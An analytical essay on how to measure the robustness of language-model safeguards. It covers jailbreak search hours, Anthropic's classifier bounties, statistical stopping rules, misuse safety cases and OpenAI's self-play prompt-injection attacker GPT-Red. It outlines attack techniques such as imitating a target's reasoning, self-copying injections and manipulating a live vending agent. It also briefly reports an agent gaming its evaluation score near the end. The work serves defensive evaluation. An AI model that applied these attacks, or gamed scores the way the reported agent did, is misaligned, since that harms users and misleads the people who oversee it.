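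The most useful missing experiment would be to run the Institute's old jailbreaks on the released model, then give the same experts a fixed number of hours to attack it with black-box access. Running the old jailbreaks would measure the effect of the fixes, and the black-box attacks would show how much the experts had depended on inside information.

### Hours as a measure of robustness

The Institute often measures effort by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to about seven hours between models released six months apart. Time has an advantage over a success rate here because it can keep rising even when experts eventually jailbreak every model.

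But a search can end early by luck. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of searching, and each published time comes from a single search, a seven-hour search would be consistent with a true average of about 2 to 277 hours, at 95% confidence. A ten-minute search would be consistent with an average of about 3 minutes to 6.6 hours.

If two models were equally robust, the longer time would be at least 42 times the shorter in only about 5% of comparisons, so the later model in Davies' comparison was probably harder to break, though how much harder is very uncertain. Times of six hours for GPT-5.5 and seven for another model would not show that the second was more robust.

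The time needed to break the safeguards also depends on the attackers' skill. The Institute's team has spent years on this work and starts each search with what it learned from earlier ones. If the team can now break the same safeguards faster than it could have two years ago, a rise from minutes to hours understates the improvement in defence. Someone without that experience might need weeks or never succeed.

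The time an attack takes also depends on the attacker's access. Live classifier labels let an attacker discard bad ideas quickly, so hours under grey-box access aren't comparable to hours under black-box access. It is also unclear from "six hours" alone whether one person worked for six hours or three people worked for two, or how much of the search they left to software. The Institute also published work on automated attacks in February 2026, which will likely make human hours harder to interpret.

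The estimated price depends heavily on the choice of attack. At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, the six hours spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200. FAR.AI's random search, which found nothing on that model, implies an average of more than $14,200 for models where it found nothing. Random search is the wrong attack to price for anyone who can hire the right expert. However, such experts are rare, and a wage doesn't reflect the years they spent learning.

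A report of the hours experts spent searching for attacks would be easier to use if it gave the number of people, their experience with the same developer's earlier models, their access and their tools. It should also count failed searches. If testers stop after ten hours on some models and publish only the successful searches, the average search time will look shorter than it is.

### Protection differs between kinds of harm

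A single time or price per model can hide large differences between kinds of harm. For one model, Davies reported five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms. Similarly, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, but by the second method of counting, one for chemical weapons would cost an estimated $307 on Gemini and $102 on Grok. The judge's misses in biology may account for part of this difference. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the number of expert-built universal jailbreaks fell from 10 to 0 in biology, while the model stayed about as vulnerable or became more vulnerable in the other four areas. A general improvement is unlikely to produce that pattern, so SpaceXAI probably worked on biology in particular.

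GPT-5.6's safeguards look uneven too. On OpenAI's difficult test sets, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous cases in biology and 80.6% in cyber. The two sets contain different cases, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit with the Institute's success in cyber.

Misuse may be harder to prevent in cybersecurity because OpenAI wants the model to help with debugging, security teaching and finding flaws in code, and attackers need many of the same skills. The safeguards have to distinguish defenders from attackers who may send nearly the same request.

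The biology figures also show why a test should include the whole system. By itself, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It answered 98.9% of harmless biology questions, up from 91.7%. Someone who tested only the model would report a small loss of safety. That loss could be acceptable if the monitoring around the model catches the unsafe responses.

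A model with no universal jailbreak in biology can still give dangerous answers. Two days before FAR.AI's launch, Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that Cisco researchers had got biological weapon information from major chatbots within five turns. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. FAR.AI counted an attack only if one fixed recipe worked on three quarters of the requests. A model can pass that test and still fail often against someone who approaches each request differently.

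### Newer models in autumn 2026

By November, OpenAI and Google had released newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests them with a mix of single-message and longer jailbreaks and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% on Neon, which therefore showed no sign in this test of the extra biology protection that Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to have in FAR.AI's test.

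These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts to measure progress since July. An average of 1.4% doesn't show whether any single attack works reliably enough to count as a universal jailbreak.

In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that covers one of the gaps in the Minimal Standard. It measures whether models refuse harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques, and whether they still answer harmless ones, so a developer can't do well on it just by refusing more. But the best models in July already withstood common techniques, so the index may soon be less able to distinguish the leading models unless its attacks get stronger as models become more robust.

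## Anthropic's classifiers and the hours of testing a safety claim needs

The hours that experts needed to jailbreak GPT-5.6 come from successful searches. Failed searches are also evidence, and a developer can calculate in advance how many hours of them a given safety claim requires. Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction, are a good case for trying this calculation because the company published the effort, rewards and outcome for several versions.

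### What an AI Safety Level is

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, tied safeguards to capabilities. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add a stricter set of safeguards. Each set is an *AI Safety Level* (ASL). Anthropic (2026) explains in a post on the policy's third version that the deployment standard for level 3 mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons, and attackers with fairly modest resources and expertise. The company activated level 3 for the relevant models in May 2025.

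A model's level depends on what the model can do, and it determines which safeguards the model must have. It doesn't measure how well those safeguards resist attack, so Anthropic could replace a mediocre filter with an excellent one and the model would still be at level 3.

The level 3 deployment standard in the October 2024 version of the policy required systems open to the general public to pass intensive red-teaming. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that the rewrite removed the sequence of future levels and the commitment to pause development but kept the level 3 protections.

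Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, those protections include classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", as well as red-teaming and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) to keep assessing the threat from jailbreaks. A separate, more demanding recommendation asks developers across the industry for a strong case that their safeguards are hard to get around reliably and for long. Anthropic expects to meet it but doesn't guarantee that it will.

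Red-teaming therefore has to support the claims that the current classifiers are at least as strong as the first ones and that attackers have no reliable, lasting way past them. The policy doesn't set a number of testing hours or a success rate for either claim.

### The private bounty

To build the classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is acceptable, and has a language model generate training examples from it. In the original design, one classifier checks the user's input, and a second checks the answer while the model writes it and can stop it partway.

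In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Testers received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and looked for a single method that would make the guarded model answer all ten. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards.

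None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but when the researchers required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report had more than five. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and only four to the hardest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the outcome. Sharma and colleagues believe that the best reports came mostly from exploiting weaknesses in the grading, and that many of the answers in them scored higher than their usefulness warranted.

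Simon Willison, a software developer, criticised the goal on his blog, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The researchers answer that making such a weapon takes many steps, and that a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time, although a real attacker might already know a step or look it up elsewhere.

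One reported jailbreak did seem to get answers to everything, because an implementation error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The researchers didn't count it as a universal jailbreak. Excluding it makes sense in a test of the classifiers, but a safety claim about the whole product would have to count it, since the attacker gets the same answer whichever part failed.

The prototype was also far too strict to release, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers built an improved version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the compute required by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

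### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by its classifiers, online for a week. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports the results.

| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 13,960 users, of whom 339 passed at least one question |
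| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 by the 339, over 10,000 by all users |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Rewards | Up to $15,000 per report, $95,000 paid in total | Prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, $55,000 paid in total |
| Feedback | One retry after grading, for most of the programme | Automated grader during the challenge |
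| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

No participant passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It considered another's borderline because the method needed parts of the answer as input and substantial changes for some questions. The other two passed every question, but their methods were not general enough to count as universal jailbreaks.

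The two tests probably had different targets. Anthropic had improved its classifiers since the private bounty and greatly reduced their refusals, and a filter that lets more harmless text through may also let more harmful text through. Participants in the public challenge also got quicker feedback. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could judge an answer only by trying to follow it, which is much slower than asking a grader.

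Chance could also explain the difference. The two tests together produced one universal jailbreak in about 8,400 hours. If both systems were equally robust, there would be a 44% chance of that jailbreak coming from the public challenge. Chance is a weaker explanation for the four people who passed every question, because under the same assumption all four would come from the public challenge only about 4% of the time. However, the private bounty counted single reports, while the public challenge let people pass one question at a time, so the two counts aren't quite comparable.

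### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three newer designs with the old one. The *exchange classifier* reads each answer together with the question, so it can recognise harmful content that looks innocent by itself. The *two-stage* system screens every exchange with a classifier that uses less compute and sends only the suspicious ones to a better classifier.

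The production system replaces the lightweight classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that takes almost no compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then combines both scores.

Bounty participants attacked all four systems, with maximum rewards ranging from $25,000 to $35,000. A *high-risk* find is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

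| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds that answered all eight | High-risk finds per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The production system adds only 3.5% as much computation as the last-generation one. That saving is large and easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is much less certain because it rests on a single vulnerability found in testing. If the two systems were equally robust, testing would still produce results at least this favourable to the newer one about 15% of the time.

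The comparison has other weaknesses. The systems guarded different Claude models, and for the last two systems Anthropic changed half of the questions, gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. The paper also notes that the production system's only high-risk find took 30 hours, the longest time to a first find among the four systems. This adds little evidence that the production system is more robust, because the fastest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find even if the systems are equally robust.

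The last-generation row matters most for Anthropic's policy. That system has the same basic design as the prototype, in which testers found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours. Yet bounty participants found four attacks that got it to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. Finding no universal jailbreak in one version is evidently weak evidence that a later, more permissive version of the same design is robust. The promise to stay at least as robust as the "initial" classifiers also depends on which version Anthropic counts as initial.

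### A stopping rule in hours

Suppose testers spend T hours on a system and find no universal jailbreak. If finds come at a constant average rate, the rule of three works with hours in place of attempts. At 95% confidence, the number of finds per hour, λ, is then at most

λ = 3 / T

A test of 3,000 hours without a find allows a rate of up to one find per 1,000 hours.

Whether that is low enough depends on the attackers. A threat model might assume 20 attackers a year who each spend 250 hours, or 5,000 hours in total. At one find per 1,000 hours, they would find five universal jailbreaks on average and have an over 99% chance of finding at least one. The test results are also consistent with a much lower rate, but they don't show that these attackers would probably fail.

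To set the effort from the claim, the developer turns the formula round. If the attackers have H hours and the developer wants them to expect no more than m finds, the test needs

T = 3 × H / m

hours without a find.

| Attackers' total hours | Expected finds the claim allows | Clean testing hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 15,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 150,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 150,000 |

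When the expected number of finds is 0.1, the chance of at least one find is still nearly 10%. The private bounty paid out about $20 per estimated hour. At that rate, 15,000 hours would cost $300,000 and 150,000 hours would cost $3 million, assuming the developer could recruit enough capable testers.

By this measure, the safety claim for the production system has weaker support than the one for the prototype. The production system's 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak are consistent with a rate of up to one per 580 hours, while the prototype's 4,720 hours are consistent with up to one per 1,570. The production system may well be harder to break, but its claim has weaker support because it has been tested for less time.

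A stopping rule also has to cover what happens when testers find a weakness. With one find, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the public challenge's 3,700 hours are consistent with a rate of up to one find per 780 hours. If the developer fixes the weakness, the count of hours should start again, because the earlier testing was of a different system.

A developer who starts again often enough will eventually get a clean run by luck. If the fixes never lower the true rate of one per 1,000 hours, each start has a 5% chance of reaching 3,000 clean hours, and the chance that at least one of ten starts reaches it is 40%. The developer should therefore report every start, including the failed ones.

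### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats every hour of searching as equally productive. Active participants in the private bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each, but the one attack that got answers to all eight questions against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to develop. A thousand people who each stop after 26 hours would almost never find an attack that takes 100 hours, even though they would spend 26,000 hours in total.

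The rate can also rise during a test as participants learn. In the public challenge, all four complete passes came at the end of the week, so stopping after five days would have missed them all. The rate falls when testers run out of ideas and repeat themselves. Publishing the hours per person and the time of each find would let readers check for both effects.

The formula also assumes that attackers are no better than testers. If an attacker can do in one hour what takes a tester ten, the developer needs ten times as much testing. No attack in the bounty on the two-stage system got the model to answer all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute likewise kept breaking GPT-5.6 while static attacks failed.

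For attackers without much skill, the hours of testing probably understate how robust the defence is. Bounty participants had experience, feedback from a grader and, in the private bounty, a description of the defence. A novice working alone would have none of these. The same hours can therefore support a fairly strong claim about novices, even though they support almost no claim about experts.

One of Anthropic's published goals is to develop a red-teaming method, probably largely automated, that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bounty programme combined. Such a method would bring testers closer in skill to the strongest attackers and make it easier to do the equivalent of 150,000 hours of searching.

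Sharma and colleagues estimated the number of hours from usage logs, calibrated with participants' own reports, and they warn that the estimate may be too high. The cautious choice is therefore the low end of the interval, about 3,200 hours. For the public challenge, the count is 3,700 hours if it excludes users who never passed a question and over 10,000 if it includes them.

### From testing hours to a risk estimate

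A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out steps for building one. The developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards must handle, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence on how well they work, plans to keep checking them after release, and combines all this into an argument.

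*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through the plan for an imaginary developer. It assumes an attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, which is below the top reward in Anthropic's later bounties.

Experts first write a set of requests that such an attacker would need answered. Each red teamer then tries to get the guarded model to answer them, and the developer records how many it has answered for that person after each hour, which produces an *evasion cost curve*. The developer then adds the time it takes to replace a banned account, which is measured in a separate test.

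The next step converts time into risk. Let p(t) be the chance that an attacker who spends time t on the whole project succeeds. If the attacker makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r requests past the safeguards, then

p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

The attacker makes the same progress as before, but later. Expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average of p(t) over the time attackers are willing to spend.

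Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. With an unguarded model, an attacker needs 100 requests at five a day, which takes 20 days and gives a 30% chance of success. Getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 60 days, for a total of 80. Half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only one in twenty for 80 days, so the chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 15% to 1.5%. With two attempts a year, the expected number of successes falls from 0.3 to 0.03 a year. If the expected number without any AI model is 0.01, the guarded model adds 0.02 successes a year. The developer multiplies this by the damage from each success and compares the result with a limit set in advance.

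This lets the developer judge whether more testing is worthwhile. Suppose another 1,000 hours of red-teaming could lower the estimate of 60 extra days to 10. The developer should run those hours if 10 days would push the risk over the limit, but the extra testing wouldn't change the decision if the risk would still be below it.

A universal jailbreak posted online invalidates the calculation, because the extra 60 days disappear for every attacker at once and the expected successes rise back towards 0.3. Clymer and colleagues therefore continue the testing after release. In their example, the red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, watches public forums and may buy jailbreaks on black markets, and the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, which uses illustrative numbers, the risk crosses the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears,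 so a month is fast enough.

Continuous testing also shortens the period the stopping rule has to cover, from a year to a month if the developer can find and fix a jailbreak within a month. The 20 imagined attackers spend about 420 hours a month, so keeping their expected finds below one takes about 1,250 clean hours of testing, compared with 15,000 for a year. They may still find several jailbreaks over the year, but each one stops working before most attackers can finish a project that takes months.

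This argument fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, because the damage would come before the repair. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. They also describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, since experts have to guess how many people will try to cause harm and how long they will persist. Guessing cautiously at every step is one remedy, but the combined caution can produce a false alarm that burdens a developer whose safeguards are adequate.

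## GPT-Red, an attacker trained against improving targets

A developer who keeps testing after release needs attacks that get stronger as the model gets harder to break. To produce such attacks, OpenAI trains the attacker and its targets together. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting attacker, a language model that mainly writes prompt injections, and explains how the company used it to make GPT-5.6 more robust.

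OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attacker, trained with reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent. GPT-Red is a far larger effort. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

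### What the attacker can see and change

GPT-Red may alter one thing the target reads, such as a search result, an email or a few unimportant files. It can't alter anything with special authority, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace or modify.

GPT-Red can also try out drafts on the target a limited number of times. It sometimes gets back a full record of what the target did, often including the probability the target assigned to each token. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but the probabilities put it between black-box and white-box. Someone who plants an email in a stranger's inbox would see much less, so GPT-Red is a better model of a well-informed attacker than of a typical one.

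### One round of self-play

In *self-play*, two sides improve by competing with each other, as programs for chess and Go have done. A round of GPT-Red's training has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a scenario, in which a user has given an agent a task, and picks a target model from a pool.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool, and what the attack should achieve, such as getting the agent to send a password to a stranger.
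3. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the target, reads the result and revises. It then submits a final version, and the program discards the trial runs.
4. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the target carries on with its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the target does what the attack was meant to make it do. The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
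7. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of both models, so that each becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

In one scenario, a user asks for a PDF schedule for a sports camp, and the attacker tries to slip a false payment instruction into it. A target that abandons the schedule because a web page looks suspicious resists the attack but fails to do its job. Rewarding the target for finishing the task discourages the kind of robustness that PIGuard showed, which interfered with ordinary work.

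The validity checks are needed because an attacker under training will cheat if cheating is rewarded. It might edit part of the conversation that no real attacker could reach. In the jailbreak scenarios, it might paste harmful text into its own prompt and ask only for a translation, which would give a real user no new harmful information.

Self-play also helps keep the attacker's task at a useful difficulty. Reinforcement learning compares attempts that earned more reward with attempts that earned less. If every attack succeeds because the target is weak, a crude attack earns as much as a clever one, and training does not favor the clever one. If every attack fails, none earns any reward, and there is again no difference to learn from. These are the same ceiling and floor effects that spoil tests.

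Wallace and colleagues observed this process in a smaller experiment. The attacker's success rate rose when it discovered a new kind of attack, fell when the target learned to resist it, and rose again with the next discovery. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the target's instructions. It later learned to imitate the target's reasoning, so that the target treated the planted text as reasoning it had already done. Targets became more robust, and did so faster, when they trained against this improving attacker than when they trained against one with fixed weights.

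### Why the attacker needed several targets

In early runs with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This is a good way to earn rewards, since an attack that works on the only target will keep working until that target learns to resist it. But it makes the attacker a poor red teamer, because the next model may not have the same weakness.

The researchers therefore added more targets, including some that were very robust to different kinds of attack. No single trick worked on all of them, so the attacker had to use its trial queries to find each target's weaknesses. When it trained against nine fixed models, many of the attacks it found on one failed on the other eight.

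This seems to conflict with the 2025 prompt-injection challenge, the Gray Swan contest that CAISI described. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the contest, reports that 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. But contestants could switch between models and often reused attacks that had worked on another one, which favours attacks that transfer. GPT-Red earned its reward from one target at a time, so the reward did not favour such attacks. Testers should therefore not assume that a trained attacker's saved attacks will measure the robustness of any model other than the one it wrote them for.

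A second danger in self-play is that the two sides cycle through the same strategies, because an attacker that learns to beat the current target may forget how to beat earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by running attackers from different points in training against targets from different points. Later attackers were better at breaking almost every version of the target, old or new. An attacker trained against fixed targets improved mainly against those targets and did worse on others.

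### Learning from failed attempts

Some of GPT-Red's strength comes from using its queries one after another. To measure this, the researchers took a language model with no attack training and let it query the target a fixed number of times. In one condition it made independent attempts, as in best-of-N, and in the other it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. Sequential queries succeeded more often for the same number of queries, and the advantage grew as that number increased.

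For example, in one test GPT-Red discovered a secret four-digit PIN by narrowing the range of possible numbers with each query. Halving the range each time takes at most 14 queries, while guessing without repeats takes about 5,000 tries on average. This example is extreme because few attacks give such clear feedback.

Attack training adds to this advantage. GPT-Red had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 for the same number of trial queries, and it also tended to use more queries. Because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, this comparison comes close to separating the effect of attack training from that of general capability, which the study of 600 model pairs couldn't do.

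The difference appeared mainly on hard tasks. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. They could choose which task to try next and apply what they learned from one task to another. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. A tester who had used only the easy tasks would have concluded that the training achieved little. The size of GPT-Red's advantage is uncertain because there were only ten tasks and three runs per attacker, but an advantage mainly on harder tasks is what one would expect from an attacker trained against robust targets.

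GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then used its attack on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

### The comparison with human red teamers

In most scenarios of the 2025 challenge, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

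OpenAI rebuilt the contest's scenarios, removed the human attacks and had its own models write new ones against GPT-5.1. Its launch post, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and people on 13%.

The 13% figure for humans is probably an average over individual attacks. It can hardly be the share of scenarios that the contestants broke between them, because in the contest itself people broke even the most robust model in 35% of its scenarios. Across all 13 models, 12.8% of the attacks that people submitted for judging succeeded, though the similarity may be a coincidence. An average contestant's success rate is easy to reach. Even GPT-5.5 did about as well when it wrote a single attack and could not test it first.

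The contestants also had less time with GPT-5.1, which joined only for the second of the two main waves, and they made fewer attempts on it than on the other models. The comparison in the twelve-defence study favoured the people instead. GPT-Red's lead is probably too large for these differences to explain, but "84% against 13%" overstates its advantage over a strong team of people.

Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than human red teamers in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it does not. The test gave everyone the same scenarios and goals, so it couldn't measure how well human experts choose where to attack, which is much of their skill.

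### Making the test harder than the training

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Testing the model on the same attacks, a common fault in the tests of the twelve defences, would have shown mainly that it had learned to recognise them. Splitting the attacks randomly into training and test sets would be only a little better, because both sets would be equally difficult.

The researchers instead ran each attack several times against a reference model and ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded. They used the weaker half for training and the stronger half for testing. If six attacks succeeded 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 90% of the time, the training attacks would average 12% and the test attacks 63%. To do well on the test, a model has to handle attacks much stronger than any it trained on.

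Because the stronger half still comes from the same attacker and the same kinds of scenario, the researchers also held out one dataset from each area (such as web search) and one entire area, coding agents. GPT-Red had trained on coding agents but GPT-5.6's robustness training left them out, which puts the target at a disadvantage, as a good test should.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Source | Share that succeeded |
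|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks from the 2025 challenge | Contestants | 0% |
| New direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| New attacks on the rebuilt challenge | GPT-Red | Under 4% |
| Stronger half, held-out datasets and held-out area | GPT-Red | 11% to just under 50% |

In a *direct* injection, the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. The other attacks in the table are indirect.

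The same model could therefore look perfect or badly flawed, depending on the test. The held-out results probably overstate its weakness somewhat, because OpenAI picked many of those attacks for their strength and scoring errors can keep any model from a perfect result. They still contain by far the most information about what the training left unsolved. If a developer published only the first two rows, the report would be accurate but would omit nearly everything a reader needs.

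### How a fixed test set wears out

The judge did flag one of the human attacks as a success, but people who inspected it found that the judge was wrong.

The zero is less impressive given how such a set is put together. The contest organisers compiled 2,679 successful attacks, with up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. Most of them were against easily broken models. There were 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 against Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones, and none of those from the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Most of the set was therefore probably too weak to test GPT-5.6.

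By the rule of three, no successes in 2,679 independent attempts would rule out success rates above about 0.1%. New attacks succeeded far more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), citing an August update to the system card, reports that GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Sol, the most capable of the three models, had the highest rate, though the differences are small.

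These are rates per attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying would break a larger share of scenarios. But the test left out the protections OpenAI puts around the model, so real attackers should succeed less often per attempt.

A test set can quickly become too easy when developers train models against the weaknesses it reveals. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of a collection of attacks that imitate the target's reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Once a model does that well, the collection is too easy to distinguish it from a better one, but it can still be used to check that an old weakness hasn't come back. According to the system card for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, the company reused jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then ran new attacks with its latest internal attackers. Dziemian and colleagues also plan to repeat their contest every quarter with new scenarios and models.

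A trained attacker also becomes a weaker test if its training stops while its targets keep improving. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In the final test, GPT-Red could still adjust its drafts to GPT-5.6's responses, but it had never trained against that model. Nasr and colleagues argued that a fair test of a defence lets the attacker adapt last, which here would mean training GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 and measuring again. Until someone does that, "under 4%" is best read as the success rate of an attacker trained against the previous generation of models.

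Average failure rates over GPT-Red's attacks can also understate what a more specialised attacker would achieve. GPT-5.6 failed on about 4% of the saved attacks from an attacker that specialised in imitating its reasoning, roughly 80 times its failure rate on GPT-Red's direct injections overall.

### One company on every side

OpenAI built the attacker, the targets, most of the scenarios and the rules for scoring them. GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 also belong to the same family of models and probably share much of their training data. If neither side has learned about some kind of attack, the attacker won't try it, the target won't learn to resist it, and the success rate will be just as low as if the weakness didn't exist.

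The training rules can also create blind spots. If an automated check wrongly rejects a realistic kind of attack, the attacker earns no reward for it and learns to avoid it. The threat model allows a change to only one tool response or set of files, so it excludes an attack spread over two emails, even if that attack would work. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. The limited training on jailbreaks matters because outside experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch.

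The held-out tests partly answer this objection. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks even in the hardest held-out set, so it is unlikely that it merely memorised its training attacks. The tests provide much less evidence about shared blind spots, because GPT-Red wrote all of the held-out attacks. The human attacks came from outsiders, but they were old and fixed. OpenAI therefore had no attacks that were both independent and adaptive, which a full answer to the objection would need.

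There is some evidence that GPT-Red can go beyond its designers' ideas. An early version discovered attacks that imitate the target's reasoning. Contestants in the 2025 challenge used the same idea, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red found injections that make an agent copy them into its own emails or files, so that they could spread to other agents. OpenAI saw this only in simulation and has since made self-copying an explicit goal in the attacker's training.

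Both discoveries suggest that GPT-Red is inventive, but neither shows what it misses. People had also found the first kind of attack, and researchers had described self-spreading injections in 2024. A better check would be to have outsiders make new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the scenarios that GPT-Red had already tried. If they broke 20 scenarios and GPT-Red had broken 18 of those, it would be missing few of the weaknesses that outsiders can find. If it had broken only five, its low success rate would be weak evidence that GPT-5.6 is robust.

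OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders can't rerun the company's test. That is a sensible precaution with a model built to attack others, but it means readers must rely on OpenAI's account of the results. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red.

### Attack algorithms written by agents

Independent researchers can also automate the search for stronger attacks by having AI agents improve the algorithms that find them, rather than write the attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents did this starting from more than 30 published methods. On an open safety filter from OpenAI, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best existing one. On MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, the figures were 100% and 82%, even though the agents had developed the winning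 algorithm on unrelated models.

The agents mostly recombined and tuned known ideas, which suggests that many published attacks are weaker than they could be. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum that any new defence should withstand. Its code is public, unlike GPT-Red's, but the algorithms need white-box access, so outsiders can't run them directly on a closed model such as GPT-5.6.

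The agents also needed monitoring. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to game the score, for instance by making the attack string longer than the rules allowed. Its training score rose sharply, but the gain didn't carry over to the held-out requests.
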